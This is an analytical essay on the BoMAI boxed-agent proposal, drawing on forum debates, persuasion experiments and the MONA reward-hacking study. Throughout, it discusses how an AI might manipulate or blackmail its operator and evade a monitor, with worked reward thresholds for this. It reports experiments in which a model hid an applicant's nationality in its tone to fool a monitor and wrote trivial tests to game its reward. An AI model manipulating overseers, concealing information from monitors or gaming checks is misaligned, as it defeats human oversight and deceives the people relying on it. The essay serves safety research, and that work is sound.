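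The result covers environments with finitely many states that the agent can observe completely. Its proponent hoped to extend it by assuming that whenever the advisor strays from the best course, the agent can still return to it in a reasonable time. Someone objected that returning is usually impossible in the real world. The proponent replied that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately.

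## Keeping the operator's judgement reliable

The safety theorem does not guarantee that BoMAI's answers are true. BoMAI is rewarded for a correct answer only if the operator recognises it as correct, and if a false answer would earn more reward, BoMAI gives the false one.

### Answers that convince the operator

In the conference paper, Cohen and colleagues wrote that even an omniscient BoMAI would "continue to accomplish whatever task we wanted". In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai offered a counterexample in which the operator asks whether they need emergency treatment. In an episode of ten timesteps, a true "yes" might earn a reward of 1 before the operator rushes to hospital, while a false "no" earns 0.7 at every timestep, or 7 in total.

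Ending the episode after a single reward would stop BoMAI from gaining by keeping the operator in the room, but BoMAI could still gain by sounding convincing. For example, it would answer "no" if the operator would give a reward of 0.9 for a comforting "no" and 0.8 for an alarming "yes".

The operator discovers the mistake only at the hospital, after the reward is final. Designers could delay the reward until a doctor had examined the operator, but outside events could then affect the reward, and BoMAI would again have a reason to influence them. Settling the reward before the operator leaves makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but it also excludes evidence that could expose a wrong answer.

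Cohen accepted that "whatever task we wanted" has to mean a task the operator can judge without leaving the room. The operator can judge whether an answer to a difficult question sounds plausible, but not whether it is true. Paul Christiano thought this would make BoMAI uncompetitive, because someone relying on plausible answers would quickly fall behind in a complicated world where other people had less restricted AI advisers.

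### How well AI persuades people

Cohen expected manipulating the operator to be hard compared with other tasks. Dai thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that, if episodes and answers were long enough, the best way to earn reward would be hypnosis or something like it. He had in mind a world view that makes the operator generous, or a series of answers that feel deeply insightful, more than a trance.

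*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

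| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment, and the other rows use an average across experiments. The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

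The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come from how much information it supplies. It normally wrote about 294 words per message in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

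The finding about accuracy matters most for BoMAI. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If an operator judges answers the same way, the reward is a poor measure of whether those answers are true.

A shift of 13 or 14 points is far from control of somebody's mind, but it may be enough for BoMAI to get a false answer rated above a true one. If an operator would otherwise give the true answer 0.8 and the false one 0.7, raising the false answer's score by 0.13 reverses their order. BoMAI could also learn from every earlier conversation with the same operator, whereas the AI in this study had no earlier conversations with the participants.

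The experiments don't show how well a trained operator would assess a technical proposal, because they varied the skill of the persuaders but not of the people judging them, and because policy questions often have no answer that a participant could check. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so knowledge gave some protection against the AI's advantage.

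### Returning with better-informed operators

Cohen and colleagues argue that deception by an unambitious agent is not dangerous, so people can adjust the setup until it works. They suggest the following procedure:

1. BoMAI convinces the operator of a solution, and people outside later discover that it is faulty.
2. A team that understands the fault goes in to hear a new proposal.
3. In the next episode, the team asks for the best argument that this proposal will fail.
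4. The team goes back for further proposals, better able to judge them each time.

In the forum discussion, Cohen imagined a cancer researcher who tests BoMAI's research proposal in the laboratory, learns from its failure, and returns to BoMAI. He thought BoMAI would probably propose a correct idea eventually, because its proposals would have to seem plausible to a judge who kept improving.

Dai objected that BoMAI also chooses the criticism in step 3 for how convincing it sounds. The team would need another episode to criticise that criticism, and each further reply would need its own episode too. If every argument had ten plausible replies, following every chain to a depth of five replies would take 111,110 episodes, or nearly 13 years of continuous one-hour sessions.

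Cohen agreed that the search was exponential. He expected operators to become better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning, so that correct reasoning would eventually be a good way for BoMAI to seem convincing. Dai thought people might instead have many separate weaknesses, which BoMAI would exploit one after another. Dai did not know how to tell which would happen without a superintelligent AI to test.

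A laboratory can help when a test is quick and conclusive. Another commenter gave the example of advice to build wind farms, which might kill birds and let pests multiply. BoMAI would have received its reward long before anyone noticed.

### A second agent that argues the other side

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 to automate the search for counterarguments. A person asks a yes-or-no question, and two agents argue about it. One earns a reward if the person decides on "yes", and the other if the person decides on "no".

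In one variant of BoMAI, two agents debate each other. Without a sealed room, either agent could gain by seizing outside power and settling the debate in its own favour. Cohen and colleagues therefore put the agents and the operator in a sealed room, give both agents episodic objectives, and make both lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

Each agent needs some way to anticipate the other. Dai pointed out in the forum that two identical agents could not fully simulate each other. Cohen then suggested that each could assume its opponent will make the most damaging reply. Suppose agent A has these chances of winning:

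| A's argument | B replies vaguely | B gives its best rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 60% |
| False | 100% | 20% |

If A expected a vague reply, it would choose the false argument. Because it expects the best rebuttal, it chooses the true one, which would win 60 per cent of the time instead of 20. But debate helps only if the operator can recognise a good rebuttal. If the operator could not follow the rebuttal and the false argument still won 70 per cent of the time, A would choose the false argument.

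Dai also worried that a losing agent could claim that its opponent was taking over the operator's mind and that the operator must stop reading the opponent's messages. The operator could not safely check this claim with the opponent.

Cohen suggested that the operator then stop reading and flip coins to give the accuser a 25 per cent chance of winning. An agent would make the accusation only if it expected to do worse by continuing. Dai replied that this rewards manipulation, since an agent caught manipulating the operator by its opponent would still win 75 per cent of the time.

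Cohen's other answer was to make the accuser refute the manipulation in words. This assumes that exposing an attempt to mystify a judge is easier than mystifying one, a premise Cohen attributed to the debate proposal. Dai compared a possible exception to a software bug that lets an attacker take over a computer. If some text could affect people in a similar way, no rebuttal would help while the operator kept reading. Dai found no argument for the premise in the debate paper, and Cohen had little to add.

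The persuasion experiments don't settle this either. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant one partner, so nobody else was there to point out the false claims.

### A monitor who can end the episode

Cohen also proposed dividing the room in two. One operator would talk to BoMAI, while a second would watch the first for signs of hypnosis or attempts to communicate. The second operator could only end the episode. In another version, the second operator could set all the episode's rewards to 0.

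Suppose honest work earns BoMAI a reward of 0.7 at each of ten timesteps, for a total of 7. After three honest timesteps, BoMAI could manipulate the operator into giving a reward of 1 at each of the remaining seven, for a total of 9.1. If a monitor notices and ends the episode before any of those seven rewards are given, BoMAI keeps only 2.1. Manipulation has the higher expected reward unless BoMAI believes the monitor has at least a 30 per cent chance of noticing. If the monitor can also cancel the earlier rewards, the threshold falls to about 23 per cent.

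These thresholds are low, but BoMAI would look for the manipulation that a monitor is least likely to notice. An operator who was adopting a new world view could appear to be having an interesting conversation. A monitor who watched only the operator might see nothing wrong, and one who read the text might be persuaded too.

Cohen again proposed to keep adjusting the setup. Dai thought this made a catastrophe more likely than abandoning the design after the first failure, because each adjustment might lead BoMAI to a new form of manipulation. If 5 per cent of the possible forms were catastrophic and BoMAI tried 20 of them independently, the chance of trying at least one catastrophic one would be about 64 per cent. Cohen was not convinced, because nothing in BoMAI's objective favours the catastrophic forms.

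Dai also suggested limiting the number of exchanges and the length of answers. The experiment with short, slow messages supports this, although the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters. These limits would also reduce the useful information BoMAI could give.

### Blackmail

Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail more serious than a wrong answer. BoMAI could threaten damage outside the room unless the operator gave it high rewards. Because its objective doesn't include what happens outside the room, it would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards.

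The paper gives two reasons for not considering a threat from BoMAI extremely dangerous. First, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. The operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing once outside, so BoMAI could hardly make it credible. Second, a threat of existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible one available to BoMAI.

The first reply works if BoMAI needs the operator to do something recognisable, such as deliver a message. It is weaker if the operator might help unknowingly, because operators can't deliberately avoid an action they can't identify, and they can't stop acting altogether once they go home. The second reply makes the worst threat less likely, but a smaller threat could still get BoMAI an undeserved reward.

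Operators could also agree to press the exit button whenever BoMAI makes a threat. The remaining rewards would then be 0, so once BoMAI had learned the rule, it would have a reason not to threaten them.

### Ideas that spread after the operator leaves

Dai feared that very persuasive but bad ideas could spread and permanently limit what humanity achieves, even if the operator never seized power or caused human extinction. A good future might require whoever controls it to have solved certain moral and philosophical problems, and such ideas could prevent that.

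Cohen thought BoMAI might well make an operator devoted to it. But most people with an unusual motive cannot take over the world, and BoMAI has no incentive to give them the skills to do so. He thought such a surprising outcome, like other side effects, was unlikely unless something was optimising for it. He suggested looking for examples in history, and judged that Christianity was neither contagious nor harmful enough to count. He and Dai agreed that a superintelligence could probably cause this outcome if it tried, but disagreed about how likely it was to happen by accident.

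A small difference in how readily people pass on an idea can determine whether it dies out or keeps spreading. If each person who adopts it convinces 0.8 others on average, it reaches about five people in total, but if the average is 1.2, the fiftieth round alone adds about 9,100 people. BoMAI has no reason to raise this average, but an idea that makes an operator generous may also make them eager to share it.

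The follow-up to the persuasion experiments gives Cohen some support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, five to ten months after a conversation, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An operator who repeats an idea to friends also lacks BoMAI's skill at defending it. But those participants had brief conversations about policy, whereas an operator might hear the same world view from BoMAI many times.

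### Easy manipulation as a safety valve

One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* thought BoMAI was safe because its operator was easy to manipulate. A capable agent would manipulate the operator whenever it expected less than full reward, so it would never attempt anything harder. The commenter called this a safety valve, but it would also limit BoMAI's usefulness, since BoMAI would solve no problem harder than manipulating the operator.

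Cohen answered that BoMAI's safety comes from the sealed room, not from the operator being easy to manipulate. If the room leaks, the safety valve works only while the agent expects at least as much reward from manipulation as from escape. An agent that expects a total reward of 9.98 from manipulation and 9.99 from an outside plan chooses the outside plan. The commenter had allowed for an exception of this kind.

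The commenter was right that protecting the operator can make outside plans more attractive to BoMAI if the room leaks. Suppose a monitor makes manipulation less rewarding than honest work, which earns a total of 7 and is now BoMAI's best option in the room. BoMAI would then prefer an outside plan worth 8, which it would have rejected when manipulation earned 9.1.

### Rewarding better predictions

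The second variant from 2021 is meant to make BoMAI inform the operator. Cohen and colleagues call a statement "enlightening" if it helps people make better predictions. This agent receives no ordinary reward. At the end of an episode, it receives a description of a possible event, and the operator enters a probability that the event will happen. BoMAI also receives a log of how earlier events turned out.

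If the operator enters the probability c, BoMAI's score is log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it doesn't. BoMAI chooses its text to maximise the expected score. If it thinks an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, the expected scores, using base-2 logarithms, are:

| Probability the operator enters | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 |
| 90% | −0.47 |
| 99% | −0.68 |

BoMAI does best if the operator also arrives at 90 per cent, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

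Outside facts can now count against a misleading answer without giving BoMAI a reason to change those facts. BoMAI predicts the log as a sequence that does not depend on its actions, so it doesn't choose text to make a prediction come true. The sealed room is still necessary because without it, BoMAI could gain by seizing power and replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

Cohen had started with a similar idea and described it in the forum without much confidence. He noted that under a poor scoring rule, the agent could tell the operator to predict that every proposed drug would fail, since most do. Even with a better rule, an operator who asked about cancer might get a lesson in economics if that improved their predictions more. Cohen suggested having the operator predict events related to their question.

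Cohen and colleagues give no theorems for either variant. Under the scoring rule, BoMAI could still tell the operator which number to enter and explain nothing. The rule also covers only claims that eventually turn out true or false, so it misses many of the moral and philosophical mistakes that worried Dai.

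## Replacing the ideal agent with a trained one

No computer can run BoMAI, so building something like it would require replacing its ideal parts with ones a computer can handle. Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, the exhaustive method for choosing a move in a two-player game. Minimax is far too slow for chess, but they argue that nobody could have conceived of the game-playing program AlphaZero without it.

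AlphaZero's designers could test their shortcuts by seeing whether the program won. But a system based on BoMAI could earn high rewards while planning with a dangerous world-model, so good performance would not show that a shortcut had preserved the guarantee. Instead, we have to check which steps of the proofs still hold after each replacement.

### A set of models without the true world

All the theorems assume prior support. Cohen and colleagues say this assumption makes BoMAI "extremely intractable", because BoMAI has to simulate the entire world alongside many other world-models. A practical designer would choose a neural network's layout and train its weights. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^(16 billion) different models. This finite set almost certainly contains no exact model of the operator.

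Bayes' rule is still useful in that case. Suppose the operator gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 at each timestep, and the only two models put this probability at 0.6 and 0.9. Compared with the true probabilities, the first model loses about 0.03 bits per timestep and the second about 0.22. After 1,000 timesteps the first is ahead by about 190 bits, so the agent settles on the better model, though that model's error of 0.1 never shrinks.

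Prediction errors may weaken the learning theorems only by a limited amount. If the agent's predictions of total reward stay wrong by up to 1, both for its own policy and for the mentor's, it may earn up to 2 less reward than the mentor in every episode.

The safety theorem is weakened more, because its proof requires BoMAI's model to become ε-accurate, and a model with a constant error of 0.1 never does. If no model in the set becomes ε-accurate, the Space Requirements Assumption still holds but doesn't exclude any models.

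The agent may not even settle on one model, because its choices determine what it observes. Suppose it can write three kinds of answer and has two models of the operator:

| Chance of a reward | Short answer | Long answer | Answer with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| In reality | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Under model A | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Under model B | 80% | 50% | 60% |

While A is more probable, the agent writes long answers. Only half of them succeed, which favours B by about 0.32 bits per answer on average. Once B is more probable, the agent switches to short answers, and the evidence starts to favour A. This cycle continues forever, with the agent always expecting 80 per cent of its answers to succeed when only 50 per cent do. A mentor who writes answers with examples succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Both models predict this correctly, but the agent never copies the mentor because another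 kind of answer always looks better. A true model would end the cycle because it would gain on A during the long answers and on B during the short ones.

### Treating the best available model as the truth

In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen proposed treating an approximation to the true probabilities as the truth. He chose the closest approximation, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that a universal Turing machine can sample from in k steps. He argued that an agent limited to k steps has no access to any finer structure, so these probabilities might as well be the objective ones.

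This is right about some kinds of error. Suppose a machine sets each reward by encrypting BoMAI's text with a strong encryption scheme. The result is fixed in advance, but if no k-step program can predict it better than chance, an agent limited to k steps loses nothing by treating it as a coin toss.

Other errors break the proof, as in the earlier example where a rival model gained on the best affordable one by an expected factor of 1.125 per reward. The proof needs this factor to be at most 1. We can guarantee that by adding to the set every weighted average of its members' predictions. Let q be the probability that the best model gives to what happens, and r the probability that a rival gives to it. Moving a small share of weight from the best model to the rival changes the average prediction error at a rate of

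1 − E[r/q].

If this were negative, the average would predict better than the best model, which is impossible once the set contains the average. So E[r/q] is at most 1. In the example, the models' predicted chances of a reward are 0.6 and 0.9, and averaging them with weights of two thirds and one third gives the true value of 0.7.

This repair has two drawbacks. A program that averages two k-step models has to run both, so it generally exceeds the limit of k steps. Averaging also brings back the weakness that BoMAI avoids by planning with a single model. An average of the operator model ν* and the memory model ν† predicts as well as ν* as long as nobody tampers with the rewards, so designers would have to rely on the memory penalty to rank it below ν*.

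Cohen added that if his reasoning failed, BoMAI would be useless but not dangerous, provided β was set safely. But the proof that a small enough β is safe relies on comparing every larger model with the true one. If the true model has zero prior weight, the bound on the chance of failure is infinite for every β.

### Finding the most probable model

Some of BoMAI's calculations are possible but would take too long. Others are impossible because a world-model's machine can run for any number of steps between episodes. To know what the machine predicts next, BoMAI has to know whether the machine will ever start the next episode, and no general method can decide this for every machine. If designers limit the number of steps a machine may take between actions, each model's probability for the history becomes a finite calculation.

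BoMAI could in principle search an infinite set of models, because it can rule out all but finitely many. Before rescaling, a model's posterior weight is its prior multiplied by the probability it gave to the history, so the weight cannot exceed the prior. If BoMAI finds one model with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, it can ignore every model whose prior is lower than that. Since the priors add up to 1, at most 2⁵⁰⁰ models remain, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, which is far too many to check in practice.

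In the forum discussion, Cohen said he had a more tractable way to find the most probable model and would send it to another participant privately. He put the chance that the idea was hugely important at more than 1 per cent, but not very high.

Developers normally use training instead of a search. They start with one network and repeatedly adjust its weights to reduce its prediction errors. Like BoMAI, they end up with a single model, but it need not be the most probable one, and only the prior separates ν* from ν†. At β = 0.01, five extra cells of memory lower ν†'s log prior by about 33 bits. If the best model's errors over the history add up to a million bits, training that stops within 0.1 per cent of the best result can be up to 1,000 bits worse. It could therefore return either model, depending on which is easier to reach from the starting point. At β = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁷ the difference in log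 prior grows to about 5,000 bits, which exceeds that margin, but the agent would then learn much more slowly.

Designers could also train a network to predict as a universal prior would. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) generated training data with randomly chosen programs, and their results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from it. Such a network approaches an average over all programs, including ν†. It has no list of models from which designers could pick the most probable one, and no separate prior weights that they could penalise.

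However, the network's errors could matter more than ν†. If ν† has a weight of one in ten billion, it raises the predicted value of the takeover message in the earlier example by at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A network's estimate of the total reward might easily be off by 0.01, and an error of that size would determine whether the agent sends the message.

A trained predictor might also develop goals of its own. One participant in the forum discussion asked whether this problem would be much easier to avoid in networks trained to predict than in networks trained to act. The participant would bet against that at even odds, but not at odds of one to two. Cohen guessed that unwanted optimisers were about equally likely in predictors and in imitators, though he wasn't sure he had understood the question.

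### Searching for a plan

Planning for one episode is computable once the agent has a computable model, because actions, observations and rewards come from finite sets. An exact planner considers every action and every possible reply at each timestep. With two actions, ten possible replies and ten timesteps, there are 20¹⁰ paths, or about ten trillion. If each action is a string of 100 characters from an alphabet of 27, the first action alone has about 10¹⁴³ possibilities.

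Cohen had in mind a search that needs less computation, Monte Carlo tree search, which samples only some of the paths. It repeatedly picks a sequence of actions, uses the model to generate replies and records the total reward, trying actions more often if they have done well so far.

This replacement weakens the proof that BoMAI matches its mentor, but only to a limited extent. The proof requires the agent's plan to have a predicted reward at least as high as that of the mentor's policy. If the search can return a plan that falls short of that level by up to 0.3, the agent's possible shortfall against the mentor grows by 0.3. Designers could reduce the risk by adding a learned copy of the mentor's policy to the plans the search considers.

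Another forum participant preferred to handle planning by assuming that the planner has a specific property and proving what follows from it, rather than by naming a familiar algorithm.

Sampling also introduces a bias. Suppose a million plans would each earn 7, and the search estimates each one with a typical error of 0.05. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to earn about 7.24, so the agent tends to choose plans that its search overrates. These errors are harmless if they are random, but more dangerous if a learned network guides the search, because the network may consistently overrate certain kinds of message for reasons unrelated to the reward in the world-model.

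Cohen acknowledged a similar danger, saying it would be important to check whether each approximation makes the agent unsafe, most plausibly by creating a new way for unwanted optimisers to enter. He was content to leave that research for later, and defined BoMAI with an exhaustive search.

Both kinds of replacement appear in an early approximation of AIXI, which Cohen and colleagues cite as evidence that theories of impractical agents can lead to practical ones. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Joel Veness and colleagues (2011) replaced the set of all programs with prediction trees that use only a limited number of recent symbols. Combined with Monte Carlo tree search, these trees let the agent learn small games such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified version of Pac-Man. The agent could average over a huge number of trees with little computation because they share a simple structure.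 That structure also excludes any environment in which events from long ago still matter, such as a room with a person who remembers earlier conversations.

### Estimating what the mentor could teach

To decide when to call the mentor, BoMAI needs a probability for every pair of world-model and mentor policy. A common substitute is an ensemble, a small group of networks that designers train from different random starting points. They estimate the information gain from how much the networks disagree:

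estimated gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is the entropy of a prediction in bits. Suppose four networks predict that an episode will succeed with probability 0.9 and a fifth puts it at 0.4. The average prediction is 0.8, and the estimated gain is about 0.15 bits. With η = 0.5, the agent calls the mentor with a probability of about 8 per cent.

If the fifth network comes to agree with the others, the estimate drops to zero and the agent stops calling the mentor. An exact Bayesian agent would keep some doubt. In the earlier table, BoMAI was 99.99 per cent sure of model A and still called the mentor about once in 7,900 episodes. Five equally weighted networks cannot represent a doubt as small as one in 10,000.

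The networks may also make the same error, since they have the same design and learn from the same history. They might all predict a 90 per cent chance of success for a kind of episode in which the real chance is 20 per cent. BoMAI cannot make this mistake permanently about the mentor's episodes, because its models include the true environment, which gives a different prediction. An ensemble may not include any network that predicts correctly, so an agent that relies on an ensemble can stop exploring while it is still badly wrong.

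If the estimated gain were always at least a tenth of the exact gain, the proof would still work with smaller constants. The proof fails if the estimate reaches zero too early or shrinks much faster than the exact gain.

An overestimate causes a different problem, because the proof that exploration fades holds only if the mentor's probability of controlling an episode is at most η times the exact gain. Random differences between the networks might keep the estimate at 0.02 bits when nothing is left to learn. With η = 0.5, the mentor would then control 1 per cent of episodes forever. A set of models that omits the truth can have the same effect. The agent that keeps switching between models A and B never becomes sure of either, so it keeps expecting to learn from a mentor who writes short or long answers.

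Designers might accept this drawback. A minimum probability of 1 per cent that the mentor takes control would keep evidence coming in even when the whole ensemble was wrong. If a situation arises in one of every 200 episodes, the mentor would handle it about once in 20,000 episodes.

### Training for one episode

BoMAI is myopic because it explicitly calculates which policy earns the most reward in the current episode. Most trained agents do not choose actions this way. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights to make actions followed by high reward more probable. If the adjustment counts only the current episode's reward, benefits in later episodes do not affect it.

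This limits what training rewards, but not what the resulting network pursues. Training responds only to behaviour, so a network with a goal beyond the episode would receive the same rewards as a truly myopic one for as long as the two behaved alike, and training would not favour either. The argument from the causal diagram therefore no longer applies directly, because it concerns an agent that picks its actions to maximise the current episode's reward.

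Developers can also bring long-term incentives back by accident. In the earlier example of trade between episodes, an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to add 3 units to the next episode. If it normally earns 7 per episode, always doing this raises its average to 9. Training on single episodes discourages the sacrifice, since it lowers the current reward by 1. But if developers train 20 versions of the agent in separate rooms and keep the one with the highest average over 1,000 episodes, this selection favors a version that makes the sacrifice, even though each weight update used reward from only one episode.

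David Krueger and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In simple test environments, they found that adding an outer round of learning could lead myopic learners to change their own future inputs for later gain. They addressed this by moving learners between environments, so that a different learner received the benefit of a sacrifice. In the example with 20 rooms, moving the agents after every episode would remove most of the advantage of the version that makes the sacrifice.

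### An experiment with myopic training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that has an objective similar to BoMAI's but needs no sealed room. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through several steps, none of which would earn it alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and with the rewards that follow. MONA trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

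r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where s is the current state, r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an approval reward. An overseer sets the approval reward by judging how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and the current rewards, but not later ones. Ordinary training creates an incentive to control the later ones too. Like BoMAI, a MONA agent can still gain by misleading the person who gives the current reward.

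The MONA paper compares the two kinds of training in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the agent got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. These results come from ten training runs of each method.

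In the second environment, the same model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application after reading only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

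The agent with ordinary training hid the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher favourably, though her income barely exceeded her expenses. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described the same figures as leaving very little disposable income. The monitor detected almost none of this, and the agent made more correct decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality. When the researchers swapped nationalities in the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without knowing the nationality, and the swap had little effect on it. Each method had five training runs.

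Farquhar and colleagues warn that training an agent against a monitor can teach it to hide what it is doing, but one run of this experiment complicates that lesson. They mistakenly reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still avoided mentioning nationality and hid it in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The concealment in this run therefore did not require the monitor.

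The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Pushing in one box in 10 steps earns 0.9, while pushing in both in 30 steps earns 1.7. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the fully myopic agent with good approval rewards did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval rewards, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but at some planning horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

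### When approval depends on outcomes

The overseer must not base approval on what actually happens after an action. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this in the loan environment. For each rewritten application, they let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval reward. The agent quickly learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because the tone influenced the fixed copy. Training was still myopic, but the approval reward now measured how well the hack worked.

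They describe a range of ways to set approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in the real environment, and uses the result.
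5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer uses the final reward, which recreates ordinary training.

BoMAI is closest to the second case, because its operator judges a proposal before anyone has tried it. The sealed room rules out the last case for outside consequences. MONA has no such barrier, so it depends on designers not to let outcomes influence approval. Designers will be tempted to allow this influence because it usually produces higher measured rewards.

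*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the public version of the grid environment and confirms the difference between ordinary training and MONA for agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm for neural networks. It also adds several ways of learning the approval reward from data, as a first step towards finding where along this range the protection fails. A coding error is now a less likely explanation for the result, since a second group has reproduced it, but we cannot infer from a small grid how a capable language model would behave over a long task.

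### How long one step should be

MONA's "step" has the same role as BoMAI's "episode", since the objective stops at the end of each. But BoMAI plans across all the timesteps of its episode, so it could use early messages to win the operator's trust and exploit that trust later. If each message were a separate MONA step, training would give the early messages no credit for making later manipulation easier, though a single message could still flatter or mislead the operator.

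Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a highly capable agent, the steps might have to be very short. Even a single step can be enough for a hack that MONA does not prevent. In the programming environment, the agent could write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

Designers can also let the agent count the rewards of the next M steps. This usually improves performance but makes reward hacking more likely. It also makes the training harder to analyse, because how the agent values an action now depends on its later actions, which training is changing too. BoMAI avoids this problem by choosing its whole policy at the start of the episode.

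Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, since an agent that depends on an overseer's foresight is unlikely to learn a strategy that nobody understands in advance. Their example is a move AlphaGo played in 2016 that expert players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant.

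The experiments support one part of BoMAI's design by showing that shortening the objective can remove some multi-step hacks from trained networks. They do not test whether a network might have goals beyond its training objective. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks that reinforcement learning creates, but that a network could still pursue them for other reasons, such as a "character" its developers gave it. The language-model tasks also had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is much weaker than today's leading models.

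### Assumptions, substitutes and losses

| What the proofs use | Trainable substitute | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| A set of models that includes the true environment | The models one network design can represent | Errors may never vanish, and the agent may switch between models forever |
| The single most probable model | The network that training happens to reach | The prior may no longer decide between ν* and ν† |
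| An exhaustive search for the best plan | Monte Carlo tree search, perhaps with a learned guide | The plan may be worse than the mentor's, and the guide may have its own biases |
| The exact expected information gain | Disagreement among a few networks | Mentoring may stop while all the networks share an error |
| Explicit maximisation of one episode's reward | Training on one episode's reward, or MONA | The network may still pursue later effects, and selection across episodes may favour it |
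| A memory limit that separates the room from the outside world | Penalties on a network's hidden state and weights | Facts about the outside may stay in parts that the penalty misses |
| A sealed room | A software sandbox | Outside effects may return before the episode ends |
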